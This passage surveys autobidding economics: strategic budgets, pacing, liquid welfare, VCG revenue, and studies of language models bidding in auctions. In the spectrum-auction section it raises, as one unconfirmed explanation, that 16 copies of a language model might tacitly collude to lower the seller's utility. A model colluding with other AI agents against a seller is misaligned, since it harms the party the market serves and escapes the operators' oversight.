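*Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World* (Feng, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) studies markets where every advertiser strategically chooses the instructions it gives its autobidder. Each advertiser declares a budget and a maximum bid, either of which can be infinite, and its autobidder wins as many clicks as it can within those limits. The advertisers themselves may have more complicated preferences, such as valuing each extra click less than the last.

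The auctions are first-price, where pacing equilibria are essentially unique, so each set of instructions leads to one predictable result.

In the simplest example, two advertisers with no budget limits want one item that they can share, such as a large batch of ad impressions. Advertiser 1 values the whole item at 1 and advertiser 2 values it at 0.8. If both declare their true values and no budget, advertiser 1 wins the item but pays its full value of 1, because its autobidder doesn't try to save money. If advertiser 1 declares a budget of 0.8, and advertiser 2 declares 0.8 as both its value and its budget, advertiser 1 still wins the whole item but pays only 0.8. These declarations form a Nash equilibrium with the same outcome as a truthful second-price auction.

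In another equilibrium, both advertisers declare much smaller budgets, about 0.25 and 0.20, and split the item 5 to 4 at a price of about 0.44. Advertiser 1 gains 0.31 instead of 0.2, and advertiser 2 gains 0.16 instead of nothing. An advertiser may therefore declare a small budget for purely strategic reasons, so a platform can't assume that it is short of money.

Some markets have no stable set of declarations unless advertisers randomise. Feng and colleagues give an example with two items and two advertisers, each of which values its favourite item at 1 and the other at 1/2. Each has a true budget of 1/2. If both declare it truthfully, each wins its favourite item for 1/2. But either could declare a budget of 1/4 and still win that item, because the other advertiser bids only 1/4 on it. Every other division of the items also gives one advertiser a reason to change its declaration.

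Despite this, strategic declarations do limited damage to efficiency. In any Nash equilibrium without randomisation, liquid welfare is at least half of the best possible, and no better guarantee holds in general. If advertisers randomise, or don't know each other's preferences, the guarantee falls to a quarter.

The proof considers an advertiser that wins much less than it would in the best allocation. If prices are low, it could profitably declare a larger budget, so the market isn't in equilibrium. If prices are high, the other advertisers must be paying a lot. They wouldn't willingly pay more than their items are worth to them, so the value they get makes up for much of the loss.

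The guarantee requires that advertisers can declare budgets. If they can set only maximum bids, the worst-case loss grows in proportion to the number of advertisers, because an advertiser can't protect itself against spending far more than it expected. Maximum bids matter less, since the same guarantees hold when advertisers can declare only budgets.

### Return targets instead of budgets

Li and Tang (2022), in *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, study value maximisers that have a return target and no budget. A return target caps the ratio of spending to value, so a bargain lets the bidder pay more for other items, whereas every purchase under a budget leaves less to spend. For example, a bidder that may pay up to 1 per unit of value and buys an item worth 2 for 1 can then pay up to 3 for another item worth 2.

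A losing bid still sets the price that the winner pays, so one bidder can force another to cut back here too. In the two-item market that could turn chaotic, each bidder values its favourite item at 2 and the other at 1. Both bidders can settle at a multiplier of 2 and win their favourites. But if bidder 1 uses a multiplier of at least 2 and bidder 2 uses 1, bidder 1 wins both items. It pays 1 + 2 = 3 for items worth 3 to it, which just meets its target, and bidder 2 wins nothing. Either bidder can thus push the other out of the market by committing to a high multiplier.

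An advertiser can also gain by misreporting its target in a second-price auction. Li and Tang construct a market where an advertiser wins more value after demanding a better return, even though this normally means bidding less. The advertiser initially shares an item with a second advertiser. When the first lowers its bids, the second can't take over the whole item without missing its own target, so it lowers its bids too, and so does a third. A fourth advertiser then pays less for its items and raises its bids, which makes other items more expensive for the second and third. After further adjustments, the second gives up part of the shared item, and the first ends up with more than it had originally. To exploit this deliberately, an advertiser would need to know a great deal about its rivals' values.

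Li and Tang find that in first-price auctions these advertisers do best by reporting their targets truthfully, whatever the others report. This result holds only if they place no value on leftover money. The advertisers in the one-item example do value it, and they gain by declaring false budgets in first-price auctions. Li and Tang expect the incentive to misreport to shrink as more bidders compete, and it does shrink in the experiments with second-price auctions.

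## Language models as bidders in repeated VCG auctions

A pacing autobidder follows a fixed formula, whereas a language model generates a bid from a prompt that describes the auction and usually includes the model's past results. Either may bid below its value because its budget is limited, but a language model may also do so because it misinterprets the payment rule or because of how its instructions are worded.

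### The spectrum experiment

Lotfi and Ghrayeb tested a language model in repeated VCG auctions with budgets. In their simulation, 16 wireless devices in vehicles compete for six channels from one base station in each of 20 rounds. Each device needs a certain number of channels, values each at 1.0 to 3.5, and bids one price per channel. It gets all the channels it needs or none. The base station accepts the requests with the highest total bids after subtracting a reserve price of 1.2 per channel, and charges VCG payments on top of that price.

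Each device wants only one bundle, so if its budget covered a single round, it would only need to cap its bid. Truthful bidding is suboptimal here because the budget must last all 20 rounds.

One device always bids its value. Another takes its bids from gpt-5-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in August 2025. The remaining 14 use a shading formula:

bid = βv + (1 − β)c, where β = log(f + 1) / log F.

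Here v is the device's value, c is the latest clearing price, f is the number of rounds the device has just lost in a row, and F is the number of losses after which it must sit out some auctions. The bid never exceeds v. With v = 3, c = 1.5 and F = 8, the device bids 1.5 after a win, 2 after one loss, 2.5 after three and 3 after seven. The bid rises with consecutive losses but does not depend on the budget or the number of rounds left.

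The model's prompt contains the device's value and budget, the number of channels it needs, past clearing prices, and the device's own past bids and results. The model returns a bid and a short explanation. Its weights stay fixed, so it can adapt only through the past prices, bids and results in its prompt.

Lotfi and Ghrayeb simulated two kinds of budget. When they refilled the budgets before every round, the model won about as often as the truthful bidder and earned about as much. When each device had a fixed budget of 15 for all 20 rounds, the model clearly earned more than the truthful bidder. On average, the truthful bidder last won around round 4, the shading devices around round 12, and the model around round 17.

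### Why the refilled-budget result is weak evidence

Lotfi and Ghrayeb interpret the first result as a sign that the model recovers truthful bidding when the VCG assumptions hold. But each refill covers only about one channel at the reserve price, and about half of the refills would fall just short of that. A device that values a channel at 3 and one that values it at 1.5 would both bid about 1.2.

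Lotfi and Ghrayeb don't explain how they treated bids above the budget. If the simulation enforced these budgets, a truthful bidder and a shading bidder would place nearly the same bids, and whichever received the larger refill would win. If it didn't, the budgets didn't limit bidding, and the result is a fair test of truthful bidding in separate auctions.

### What the model did with a fixed budget

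The second result has a clearer explanation. The truthful bidder spends its money while prices are high. As other devices run out of money, prices fall, and a bidder that has some left can buy cheaply.

For this test, however, Lotfi and Ghrayeb changed the prompt to instruct the model to "maximize cumulative utility while never exhausting the budget before the last episode". The other bidders had no such instruction. The late wins therefore show that gpt-5-mini can follow an instruction to save money and that saving helped in this market, but not that the model worked out the need to save from its own results.

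The comparison also has no bidder that uses adaptive pacing, so we can't tell whether the model did better than a simple rule. To see why this matters, suppose a device needs one channel per round, values it at 3 and has a budget of 15. The price is 2.4 in the first 12 rounds, close to the average seventh-highest of 16 values drawn uniformly between 1.0 and 3.5. It then falls to 1.2 for the last eight rounds because most rivals have spent their budgets.

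| Bidding rule | Wins at 2.4 | Wins at 1.2 | Last win | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 6 | 0 | round 6 | 3.6 |
| Adaptive pacing (η = 0.5, starting at μ = 0) | 4 | 4 | round 16 | 9.6 |
| Half the value in every round | 0 | 8 | round 20 | 14.4 |
| Best plan in hindsight | 2 | 8 | round 20 | 15.6 |

Every alternative, even a fixed multiplier, beats truthful bidding by a wide margin. Adaptive pacing does worse than the fixed multiplier because it tries to spend steadily when prices are about to fall. A model that beat adaptive pacing here would have shown some foresight.

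It is also unclear how much of the measured difference is luck. Lotfi and Ghrayeb report average rounds for the last wins, but not the number of runs averaged or any error bars. The model and the truthful bidder also controlled different devices, each with its own randomly drawn value. A fairer test would give the same device the same values under each bidding rule and repeat this for many random draws.

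### When every device uses the model

Lotfi and Ghrayeb then compared three markets. In each, all 16 devices had fixed budgets and used the same bidding method. When all of them used the language model, the base station's utility was much lower and the devices kept more of the gains than when all bid truthfully or all used the shading formula.

The base station's utility is its payments minus 1.2 for each channel sold, so when prices drop, it falls by a larger percentage than revenue does. The devices have a combined budget of 240, and 120 channels are available. If they pay 2.4 per channel, their money runs out after 100 channels, and the base station's utility is 120. If they pay 1.5, they buy all 120 channels for 180, and its utility is 36. Revenue is 25% lower in the second case, and utility is 70% lower.

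Budgets alone would explain only part of such a fall. Devices that paced themselves perfectly would spend the whole 240 on the 120 channels, or 2 per channel, leaving the base station with 96. A utility far below 96 would mean the devices had shaded their bids and still ended with money left, which no bidder does in a pacing equilibrium. The instruction never to run out early could cause this by making all 16 copies of the model too cautious, and so could tacit collusion. Lotfi and Ghrayeb don't report how much money was left, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

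Sellers can gain when every trader uses the same model. Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub (2026), in *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets*, used gpt-5-mini to trade for ten households selling solar power and ten buying it. Buyers could instead buy from the utility at 20 cents per unit, and sellers could sell to it at 10. Over 100 rounds the price rose from about 14 cents to 18, above the equilibrium of 15, and was still rising at the end. The buyers kept accepting higher prices because any price below 20 was better than buying from the utility.

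This market is a double auction, in which both sides bid and truthful bidding isn't a dominant strategy, and the households have no budgets. But the study also compares the model with a simple learner that usually picks the price that has earned the most so far and sometimes tries a random one. The learner took about 40 rounds to trade as much as the model did from the start. In a run of only 20 rounds, a language model may have a similar advantage over pacing rules that start from a poor guess.

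### Is there really no benchmark?

Lotfi and Ghrayeb use no stronger baseline because, they argue, bids proportional to value are provably near-optimal only in single auctions without a budget. They call finding a comparable benchmark for repeated truthful auctions with shrinking budgets an open problem.

This understates what is known. The result they cite, from *Autobidding with Constraints*, covers one budget spread over many auctions, and Harris and colleagues' regret bound applies to a learning bidder in repeated VCG auctions. If the rivals' bids are given, a computer can find the best plan for the 20 rounds directly.

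Some assumptions behind these results do fail in the spectrum market:

- **Rivals' bids don't depend on the bidder.** The shading devices react to the latest price, and a losing bid can use up a winner's money sooner.
- **The market is stable.** Prices fall as devices run out of money, so the rounds aren't independent draws from one distribution.
- **Each purchase is small.** If the truthful bidder won all of the first four rounds, it spent about a quarter of its budget each time.
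- **The run is long.** Harris and colleagues' bound was uninformative for fewer than about 260 auctions in the example worked out earlier, and here there are 20.
- **Losing has no further cost.** A device that loses too often must sit out some auctions, so a win can be worth more than the channels themselves.

Newer theory covers some of these cases. The benchmark in *Optimally Pacing Budget Spending and Learning* (2026) allows uneven spending, so it permits a comparison with a bidder that saves its money for the cheap final rounds.

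*Robust Temporal Guarantees in Budgeted Sequential Auctions* (2026) studies a pacing learner whose budget-limited rivals collude to win as many auctions as they can. If the learner holds a share s of the total budget, the rivals win at most (1 − s)T + 3√T of T auctions, whether the auctions are first-price or second-price. With a tenth of the budget and 10,000 auctions, the learner wins at least 700 if every item sells. With the same share and only 20 auctions, the bound on the rivals' wins is 31, which is more than the number of auctions, so the learner is not guaranteed any wins.

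We don't yet know how 16 budgeted devices would bid if each responded optimally to the others over a short run. Even without an answer, researchers could set a practical benchmark by rerunning the simulation with the model's device using each fixed multiplier between 0.3 and 1, then comparing the model with the best of them.

### Second-price auctions without a budget

Other experiments test whether language models bid truthfully when they should. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports second-price auctions with three bidders whose values were evenly spread between 0 and 49. All three bidders in an auction used the same model, and each was asked to maximise its expected profit. The table shows the average distance between bid and value, as a percentage of the average value. The last column covers only bids more than 2%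 away from the value.

| Bidder | Average error | Direction of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.20% | only one such bid |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.01% | all too low |
| People in laboratory experiments | 5.65% | about 92% too high |
| GPT-4o | 8.69% | 81% too low |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.72% | about two thirds too high |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.89% | 94% too low |

The human figures are estimates that Shah and colleagues reconstructed from published averages. Each model's figure rests on 87 to 270 bids.

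The spectrum experiment uses GPT-5-mini, which bids almost exactly its value in ordinary second-price auctions. Its match with the truthful bidder under refilled budgets can therefore be explained without assuming that it adapts to past rounds. Shah and colleagues also let bidders see the results of earlier auctions and found no meaningful learning. The models underbid from the first auction, so their errors differ from those of the no-regret agents that stop learning once they always lose.

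Language models often bid below their value because they apply the wrong rule. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, asked four models to write a short plan before each bid. The most common plan was to bid slightly below the value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense in a first-price auction but not in a second-price one. When a plan named an amount, the bid nearly always matched it. This shading has nothing to do with budgets, learning from payments or manipulating rivals.

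Models also bid close to truthfully in the second-price auctions of *InfoBid* (2025). They always bid exactly their estimated value when they had full information about it, but deviated in some cases where the seller disclosed less. Even the strongest models do worse when they don't know their value. GPT-5-mini's error in second-price auctions rose to 14.8% when Shah and colleagues gave bidders only a noisy signal of an item's common value. *How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* likewise finds that ChatGPT and DeepSeek deviate systematically from equilibrium bids in common-value auctions.

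In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran a VCG auction for one item, with three bidders that valued it at amounts such as 40, 65 and 90. They tested two Llama models in 30 trials each. The larger model, Llama 4 Scout, bid exactly 90 as the top bidder every time. Llama 3.1 8B did so only once, and its other bids ranged from 75 to 100.

The bidder with the highest value won the item in all 60 trials. This was an easy test of efficiency, because any bid from 75 to 100 beats a rival that bids about 65, and the winner pays the rival's bid. The smaller model's mistakes therefore did not reduce its payoff. If the values had been 90 and 85, a bid of 75 would have lost the item. Llama 4 Scout's 30 identical bids show that it is consistent on this question, but they are weaker evidence of how it would bid with other values.

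Truthful payment rules don't guarantee efficient outcomes if the models bid badly. In *BLAST*, Abognah and Basir (2026) had language-model agents trade spectrum rights on a blockchain. Second-price auctions did best of the three formats tested but captured at most 71% of the possible surplus, while truthful bidding, by their analysis, would have captured all of it. The models still outperformed agents that used a simple rule.

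Language models may be particularly weak at using long histories of numbers, which a bidder in thousands of auctions would depend on. In *LBM* (2026), a study of automated bidding, language models that received the numbers as text did worse than *LBM* variants with extra layers for numerical data.

### How wording and format change the bids

Zhu and colleagues changed only the prompt text and kept the values and payment rule fixed. Across the four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B), bids differed from values by an average of about $3.20, with values between $0 and $49.

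| Change to the prompt | Average error before | Average error after |
|---|---|---|
| Sets out what happens if the bid wins or loses | $3.20 | $1.29 |
| Explains that the bid decides whether one wins, not the price | $3.20 | $1.95 |
| Asks the model to consider the worst case for each bid | $3.24 | $3.07 |
| Asks the model to think about its opponents' behaviour | $3.16 | $3.93 |
| Tells the model that it is risk-averse | $3.20 | $4.71 |

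The first two changes helped, but neither result is significant at the 5% level after Zhu and colleagues correct for the 20 prompts they tried. Thinking about opponents made bids worse. A second-price bidder does not need to predict them, but thinking about them could be useful in a repeated auction with a budget, because future prices matter.

Changing the auction format helped most. In an ascending clock auction, the price rises step by step and each bidder only decides whether to stay in. Gemma's average bid was $5.30 below its value with sealed bids, but its exit price in the clock auction was only $0.30 below. A clock auction is *obviously strategy-proof*, meaning that at any point where a bidder might deviate, the worst result of following the truthful strategy is at least as good as the best result of deviating. A bidder with a budget for many auctions would still need to know μ to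 decide when to leave.

Zhu and colleagues chose these models because they make enough mistakes to study. They note that more capable models already bid close to truthfully, so better prompts can improve their bidding only a little.

### Does VCG fail when preferences depend on the prompt?

Guo (2026) makes a stronger claim in the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, that VCG auctions can't be truthful for language models. The same model may prefer outcome a under one prompt and outcome a′ under another. Guo's theorem is that, for some assignment of prompts, at least one agent gains by reporting the preferences it would have had under a different prompt.

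In the proof, Guo considers an agent that prefers a to a′ by an amount D under its actual prompt. The auctioneer chooses a if the agent reports truthfully and a′ if it reports the other preferences. Guo then picks the other agents' values so that they prefer a to a′ by slightly more than D, and concludes that the agent gains from the false report.

That conclusion depends on a payment formula with the wrong sign. Guo sets the payment equal to what the others get when the agent takes part, minus what they would get without it, which is the reverse of the VCG payment. Suppose agent 1 values a at 10 and a′ at 6, and agent 2 values a at 5 and a′ at 0.

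| Agent 1's report | Outcome | VCG payment | Gain under VCG | Payment in Guo's formula | Gain with Guo's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True preferences | a | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Preferences from the other prompt | a′ | 5 | 1 | −5 | 11 |

Guo's formula has the auctioneer pay agent 1 for the harm it causes agent 2. Under the VCG payment, agent 1 has to cover that harm, so lying leaves it 9 worse off. Lying can't benefit agent 1 under VCG for any choice of values, because it would help only if a′ had a higher total value than a, and the auctioneer would then have chosen a′ after the truthful report.

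The general VCG proof also rules out the theorem, because the proof applies to any valuation, whatever its origin. If a prompt gives an agent a valuation, reporting that valuation is a dominant strategy under that prompt.

Prompts can still cause losses in a VCG auction by giving the agent the wrong valuation. Suppose an item is worth 6 to a company, but the prompt leads its agent to value it at 10. If the highest rival bid is 8, the agent wins and pays 8, so the company loses 2. The agent reported its valuation truthfully, but the premise that the bidder knows its value was false. Guo acknowledges that the argument assumes agents know their own values under the prompt they receive.

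In their experiments, Zhu and colleagues gave each model an explicit value for the item, so the prompt could not change what the item was worth. Risk aversion should not change the bids either, because bidding one's value is a dominant strategy in a second-price auction. The lower bids under the risk-averse prompt were therefore mistakes rather than a reflection of new preferences.

Guo's own measurements suggest that changes of preference are a minor issue. From 500 game situations, Guo estimates that changing the prompt reverses a model's preference with a probability of 1.5% to 3.1%, depending on the model. The model fails to choose its best action within two steps of looking ahead with an estimated probability of 11% to 19%. Guo recommends obviously strategy-proof auctions as the remedy. The clock results support that advice because the format makes the best action easier to recognise,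 not because VCG's guarantee fails.

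## Effects on efficiency and seller revenue

When budgets or learning lead bidders to bid something other than their true values, items may go to different bidders and the seller may earn less. The size of the efficiency loss depends on whether it is measured by what items are worth to bidders or by what bidders can pay, since a budget can make the two differ.

### Liquid welfare

The usual measure of efficiency is the total value that bidders receive. Suppose one bidder values an item at 100 but has a budget of 1, while another values it at 10 and has a budget of 10. In a second-price auction they bid 1 and 10, so the richer bidder wins, pays 1, and receives a tenth of the possible value. If the poorer bidder valued the item at 1,000, the bids and payment would be the same, but the winner would receive only a hundredth of the possible value. Voudouris (2020), in *Simple combinatorial auctions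 with budget constraints*, uses a similar example to show that this kind of loss has no upper limit.

Yet no trade could improve the outcome. The winner wouldn't sell the item for 1, and the loser has nothing more to offer.

Liquid welfare counts each bidder's value only up to its budget. By this measure, the poorer bidder would add 1 and the richer one adds 10, so the richer bidder was the better winner. When a budget covers many auctions, the cap applies to the bidder's total value across all of them. Liquid welfare is the most that bidders are willing and able to pay for what they receive, regardless of what they actually pay. It equals total value when no bidder's value exceeds its budget.

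The best possible liquid welfare can depend on whether bidders can share an item. Suppose ten bidders each value an item at 10 and have a budget of 1. If each gets a tenth, liquid welfare is 10, but if one bidder gets the whole item, it is 1. *Efficiency of Non-Truthful Auctions in Auto-bidding with Budget Constraints* uses this case to prove that, with n bidders, an auction that never splits items may reach only 1/n of the optimum. The loss is smaller when similar items are sold repeatedly, because bidders can take turns winning.

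### How much a VCG auction can lose

Even by this measure, a VCG auction can lose almost half of the optimum. Voudouris proves this with two bidders and two items, where a bidder's value for both items is the sum of its values for each. The numbers here describe one version of that market.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Bidder 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

If both bid their full values, bidder 2 wins item 2 and owes 0.95, which it can't pay. If they instead cap each bid at their budgets, bidder 1 bids 1 for item 1, 0.95 for item 2 and 1 for the pair, and bidder 2 bids 0.9 for item 2. Bidder 1 then wins item 1 and bidder 2 wins item 2. Neither pays anything, because neither bids more for the pair than for the item it wins. Liquid welfare is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, the highest possible.

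Bidder 1 gains 1 from this outcome, but it can gain 1.05 by bidding 1 for the pair and nothing for either item alone, which wins it both items for 0.9. Bidder 2 can't stop this without bidding more than its budget, which Voudouris rules out, so bidder 1 wins both items in every pure equilibrium and liquid welfare is 1. As bidder 2's budget and bidder 1's value for item 2 both approach 1, the loss approaches half of the optimal liquid welfare. Every pure equilibrium has the same allocation, so the bidders can't avoid this loss by coordinating on a better equilibrium.

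Total value falls by only 2.5%, from 2 to 1.95. Liquid welfare falls by 47% because it counts bidder 1's items as worth 1, although bidder 1 values them at 1.95 and paid for them within its budget. A large drop in liquid welfare therefore doesn't always mean that bidders have lost much.

Selling each item in its own first-price or second-price auction has the same worst case. Voudouris proves that pure equilibria of these auctions achieve at least half of the optimal liquid welfare if no bidder's bids add up to more than its value or its budget. Allowing package bids, as the VCG auction does, doesn't improve this worst case. With many items, no auction that sells each item separately can guarantee more than about three quarters of the optimum, even if budgets are public and the auction uses them to set payments.

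### When every bidder paces

Results about equilibria apply only if the bids settle, and paced bids may not do so. Gaitonde and colleagues avoid this problem by analysing the update rule directly. When all bidders use gradient pacing, expected liquid welfare over the whole run is at least half of the optimum, minus an error term that grows roughly as the square root of the number of auctions. With ten bidders, values of at most 1 and a million auctions, the error term in the proof is about 0.02 per auction.

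The theorem allows different step sizes and any correlation between bidders' values within an auction, but values must be independent from one auction to the next. It applies to core auctions, in which no group of bidders could make a deal with the seller that would leave all of them better off, judged by their bids. First-price, second-price and generalised second-price auctions are core auctions, but some VCG auctions are not. In the earlier example of two spectrum licences, two bidders won and paid nothing, although a third had offered $2 billion for the pair. For truthful auctions in general, Gaitonde and colleagues cite earlier proofs that pacing reaches half of the optimum once the bids are in equilibrium.

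The proof compares the paced outcome with the best possible allocation:

1. A bidder whose total value reaches its budget adds its whole budget to liquid welfare, which is the most that any allocation could give it credit for.
2. For any other bidder, consider a stretch of auctions in which μ rises from 0 and eventually returns to 0. Each auction changes μ by η(p − γ), so overspending and underspending cancel, and the bidder pays about γ per auction. It never bids above its value, so it receives at least that much value. No allocation can credit it with more than γ per auction on average.
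3. When μ is 0, the bidder bids its true value. If it loses an item that the best allocation would give it, the winner pays at least that value. The value it misses is therefore no more than what other bidders pay.
4. Adding these up, liquid welfare is at least the optimum minus total payments. Payments can't exceed liquid welfare, because nobody pays more than its value or its budget. Liquid welfare is therefore at least half of the optimum.

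The remaining gap is that a bidder's μ might happen to be 0 in exactly the auctions where the best allocation gives it the most. The pacing rule sets μ before the bidder learns its next value, so over a long run the effect of such coincidences is small, and the error term covers it.

The argument depends on how pacing adjusts μ. Gaitonde and colleagues show that when bidders have budgets, low regret alone does not guarantee any fixed share of the optimal liquid welfare. They extend the argument to several other gradient methods, whose spending balances out in a similar way.

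Liquid welfare can be near half its maximum even when nobody needs to shade. Suppose two kinds of item alternate. Bidder 1 values the first kind at 1 and the second at 1.01, and bidder 2 values them at 0 and 1. Bidder 1's budget covers 1.1 per pair of items, and bidder 2 has plenty of money. Bidder 1 wins everything for 1 per pair. This maximizes total value, but liquid welfare is only 1.1 per pair, compared with 2 if bidder 2 won the second kind. The guarantee of one half allows for cases like this, which few people would call inefficient.

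The simulations on Bing data compared pacing methods with one another but not with the optimum, so they don't test the guarantee.

| Update rule | Liquid welfare, second-price | Liquid welfare, first-price |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient pacing | 22.84 | 23.42 |
| Optimistic gradient pacing | 22.84 | 23.41 |
| Adam | 22.65 | 23.15 |
| Fixed-percentage changes | 22.60 | 23.14 |

Gradient pacing produced about 1% more liquid welfare than Adam and the fixed-percentage rule, a small but statistically significant difference. Adam had the lowest regret exponent in second-price auctions, so the method that is best for one bidder in the long run may not be best for the market. First-price payments gave about 2.5% more liquid welfare than second-price payments under gradient pacing.

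### When VCG bidders scale by different factors

Harris and colleagues instead measure the total true value in one batch of their auction for language-model requests. Scaling bids doesn't reduce this total if every user applies the same multiplier, because the order of the bids stays the same. The total can fall only if users apply different multipliers that change that order.

With two unrelated requests, the one served first gets its full value and the other gets nothing. Suppose user A values first place at 8 and user B values it at 5. If A's multiplier is 0.7 and B's is 1, A bids 5.6 and still goes first, so total value is 8, the maximum. If A's multiplier is instead 0.5, A bids 4 and B goes first, which reduces total value to 5, or 62.5% of the maximum.

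The ratio of the two multipliers limits how much value is lost. B can overtake A only if B's value is at least half of A's, so the batch keeps at least half of its value. This bound is nearly exact when B's value is slightly above 4. Harris and colleagues prove the general version for the whole tree of requests. At each fork, they average the multipliers in each branch, giving more weight to requests with higher values, and divide the largest average by the smallest. The fraction of its value that the batch keeps is at least one divided by the largest of these ratios.

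The bound based on the largest ratio can be very pessimistic. In a worked example with six requests, it guarantees only 24% of the best value, but the actual schedule reaches 88%. The fork with the most uneven multipliers loses no value, because its branches stay in the right order. A finer version, which weights each fork by its share of the total value, guarantees 63%.

In the 60-batch simulation mentioned earlier, half the users paced their bids, each aiming to spend half of their average payment under truthful bidding. Total value was 91% of the best when each user's requests shared one opening text, and 93% when each user sent a chain of requests that built on one another. In separate tests with truthful bids, ordering requests by bid raised total value by 12% to 18.6% compared with ignoring bids. The results aren't directly comparable, but pacing losses of 7% to 9% could cancel about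 half of that gain or more.

These figures are based on total value, so a reversal counts as a loss even if user A shades its bids because it is short of money. Measured by liquid welfare, putting B first might be better, as in the example with values of 100 and 10.

### VCG and other formats under return-on-spend limits

Comparisons between auction formats often involve bidders with a return-on-spend limit instead of a budget. Liquid welfare then equals total value, because no bidder's payments can exceed the value it receives.

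*Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* (Dütting, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies shopping sites where one retailer can win several ad slots on the same page. The retailers maximise value, and each uses one multiplier of at least 1. The paper proves that under both VCG and generalised second-price payments, an equilibrium always exists and total value is at least half of the optimum. The worst case is the same under both rules.

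Their example of a loss close to one half has K equally good slots. For K = 10, retailer 1 has one product worth 10 and nine worth 0.01 each, and retailer 2 has ten products worth 1 each. Retailer 1 uses a multiplier of 100, so its weak products bid 1 and tie with retailer 2's. If it wins the ties, it takes all ten slots and pays 10 for a total value of 10.09. Total value would be 19 if retailer 2 had nine of the slots. Retailer 1 can do this because it pays only 1 for the slot showing its best product and spends the surplus on slots that are worth almost nothing to it.

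First-price auctions avoid this loss if each bidder uses one multiplier. A value maximiser then raises its multiplier until it pays exactly its value, and the highest value wins every item. According to *Efficiency of Non-Truthful Auctions in Auto-bidding with Budget Constraints*, budgets reverse this advantage because a bidder with a single multiplier may win either nothing or more than it can afford.

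| Limit on the bidders | Auction | Guaranteed share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Return on spend | VCG or generalised second-price, one multiplier | 1/2 |
| Return on spend | First-price, one multiplier | all |
| Return on spend | First-price, separate bids for each item | 1/2 |
| Budget | First-price or second-price, gradient pacing | 1/2, minus a small error |
| Both | First-price, one multiplier | 1/n |
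| Both | First-price, separate bids for each item | 1/n, or 1/2 if no item is worth more than a bidder's budget |

The share of 1/n is consistent with the guarantee for gradient pacing because that guarantee applies to a long run of auctions, in which a bidder can win some items and skip others as its multiplier moves. A fixed multiplier in a single round allows no such adjustment. The bidder's aim also matters. *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets* (2026) notes that, with one multiplier per bidder, the possible loss has no fixed limit for value maximisers with budgets but does have a limit for utility maximisers.

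Colini-Baldeschi, Klumper and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothness Meets Autobidding*, study how bidder type affects efficiency in first-price auctions with return-on-spend limits. They give each bidder a payment sensitivity from 0, for a value maximiser, to 1, for a utility maximiser. If no bidder's sensitivity exceeds 0.79, efficiency is at least half of the optimum. This guarantee falls to 46% as the highest sensitivity rises to 1. It is 63% if all bidders are utility maximisers, so the guarantee is worse for a mixture of the two types than for either type alone. The bounds also apply to the long-run average play of no-regret learners.

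Reserve prices improve these guarantees. In first-price auctions, if every reserve is at least half of the most the seller could get for the item, and all items sell, the guarantee is 67% for value maximisers and 82% for utility maximisers. A seller would have to predict values well to set such reserves. These figures don't carry over to VCG.

### What happens to revenue

In a VCG auction, a bidder's bids affect its own payment only by changing what it wins, but they also affect what other bidders pay. Dütting and colleagues compare payments in an example with three slots, whose click rates are 1, 0.7 and 0.5. Bidder 1 bids 10 and 8 for its two ads, and bidder 2 bids 15 and 6. Bidder 2 wins the first slot and bidder 1 the other two. With these bids, the seller collects 8.8 under VCG and 17.2 under the generalised second-price rule. The difference would be smaller in practice, because bidders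 would normally bid lower under the generalised second-price rule.

If bidder 1 scales down its bids, VCG payments change as follows.

| Bidder 1's multiplier | Bidder 1 wins | Bidder 1 pays | Bidder 2 pays | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | slots 2 and 3 | 4.20 | 4.60 | 8.80 |
| 0.8 | slots 2 and 3 | 4.20 | 3.68 | 7.88 |
| 0.7 | slot 2 | 1.20 | 6.02 | 7.22 |

If bidder 1 cuts its bids by 20% but keeps its slots, its own payment stays the same and bidder 2's payment falls by 20%. Bidder 1 saves money only when it loses a slot. Bidder 2 then pays more in total because it has won that slot, but the seller's total revenue falls.

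In a pacing equilibrium, every bidder that scales down its bids spends its whole budget, so any shortfall in revenue comes from bidders with money left over, whose prices have fallen. Revenue in the earlier market with four items could be as low as 3 because bidder 3 spends only 1 of its budget of 100 in one of the two equilibria. Liquid welfare is 102 in both equilibria, so it can be optimal even when revenue is very low.

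The proof of Gaitonde and colleagues implies more generally that, in the auctions their theorem covers, liquid welfare plus revenue is at least the optimum, apart from the error term. If revenue is only a tenth of the optimum, liquid welfare must be at least about nine tenths of it. Under gradient pacing, liquid welfare can come close to its worst case of one half only if the seller collects nearly everything the bidders could pay.

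Measurements of the revenue effect are scarce. Gaitonde and colleagues report liquid welfare but no revenue from their Bing simulations. In the simulation by Harris and colleagues, the pacing users' spending targets alone cut revenue by about a quarter, assuming users would otherwise pay similar amounts. This estimate excludes any fall in what the truthful users pay. The size of the cut follows from the budgets the researchers chose, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be in a real market.

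Larger measured falls in revenue have involved causes other than budgets, as with the language models told to save money and the no-regret agents that had no budgets. Occasional randomised auctions can recover most of the revenue lost with no-regret agents, but they wouldn't recover revenue lost to budgets, because a paced bidder shades its bids to save money, not for lack of feedback.
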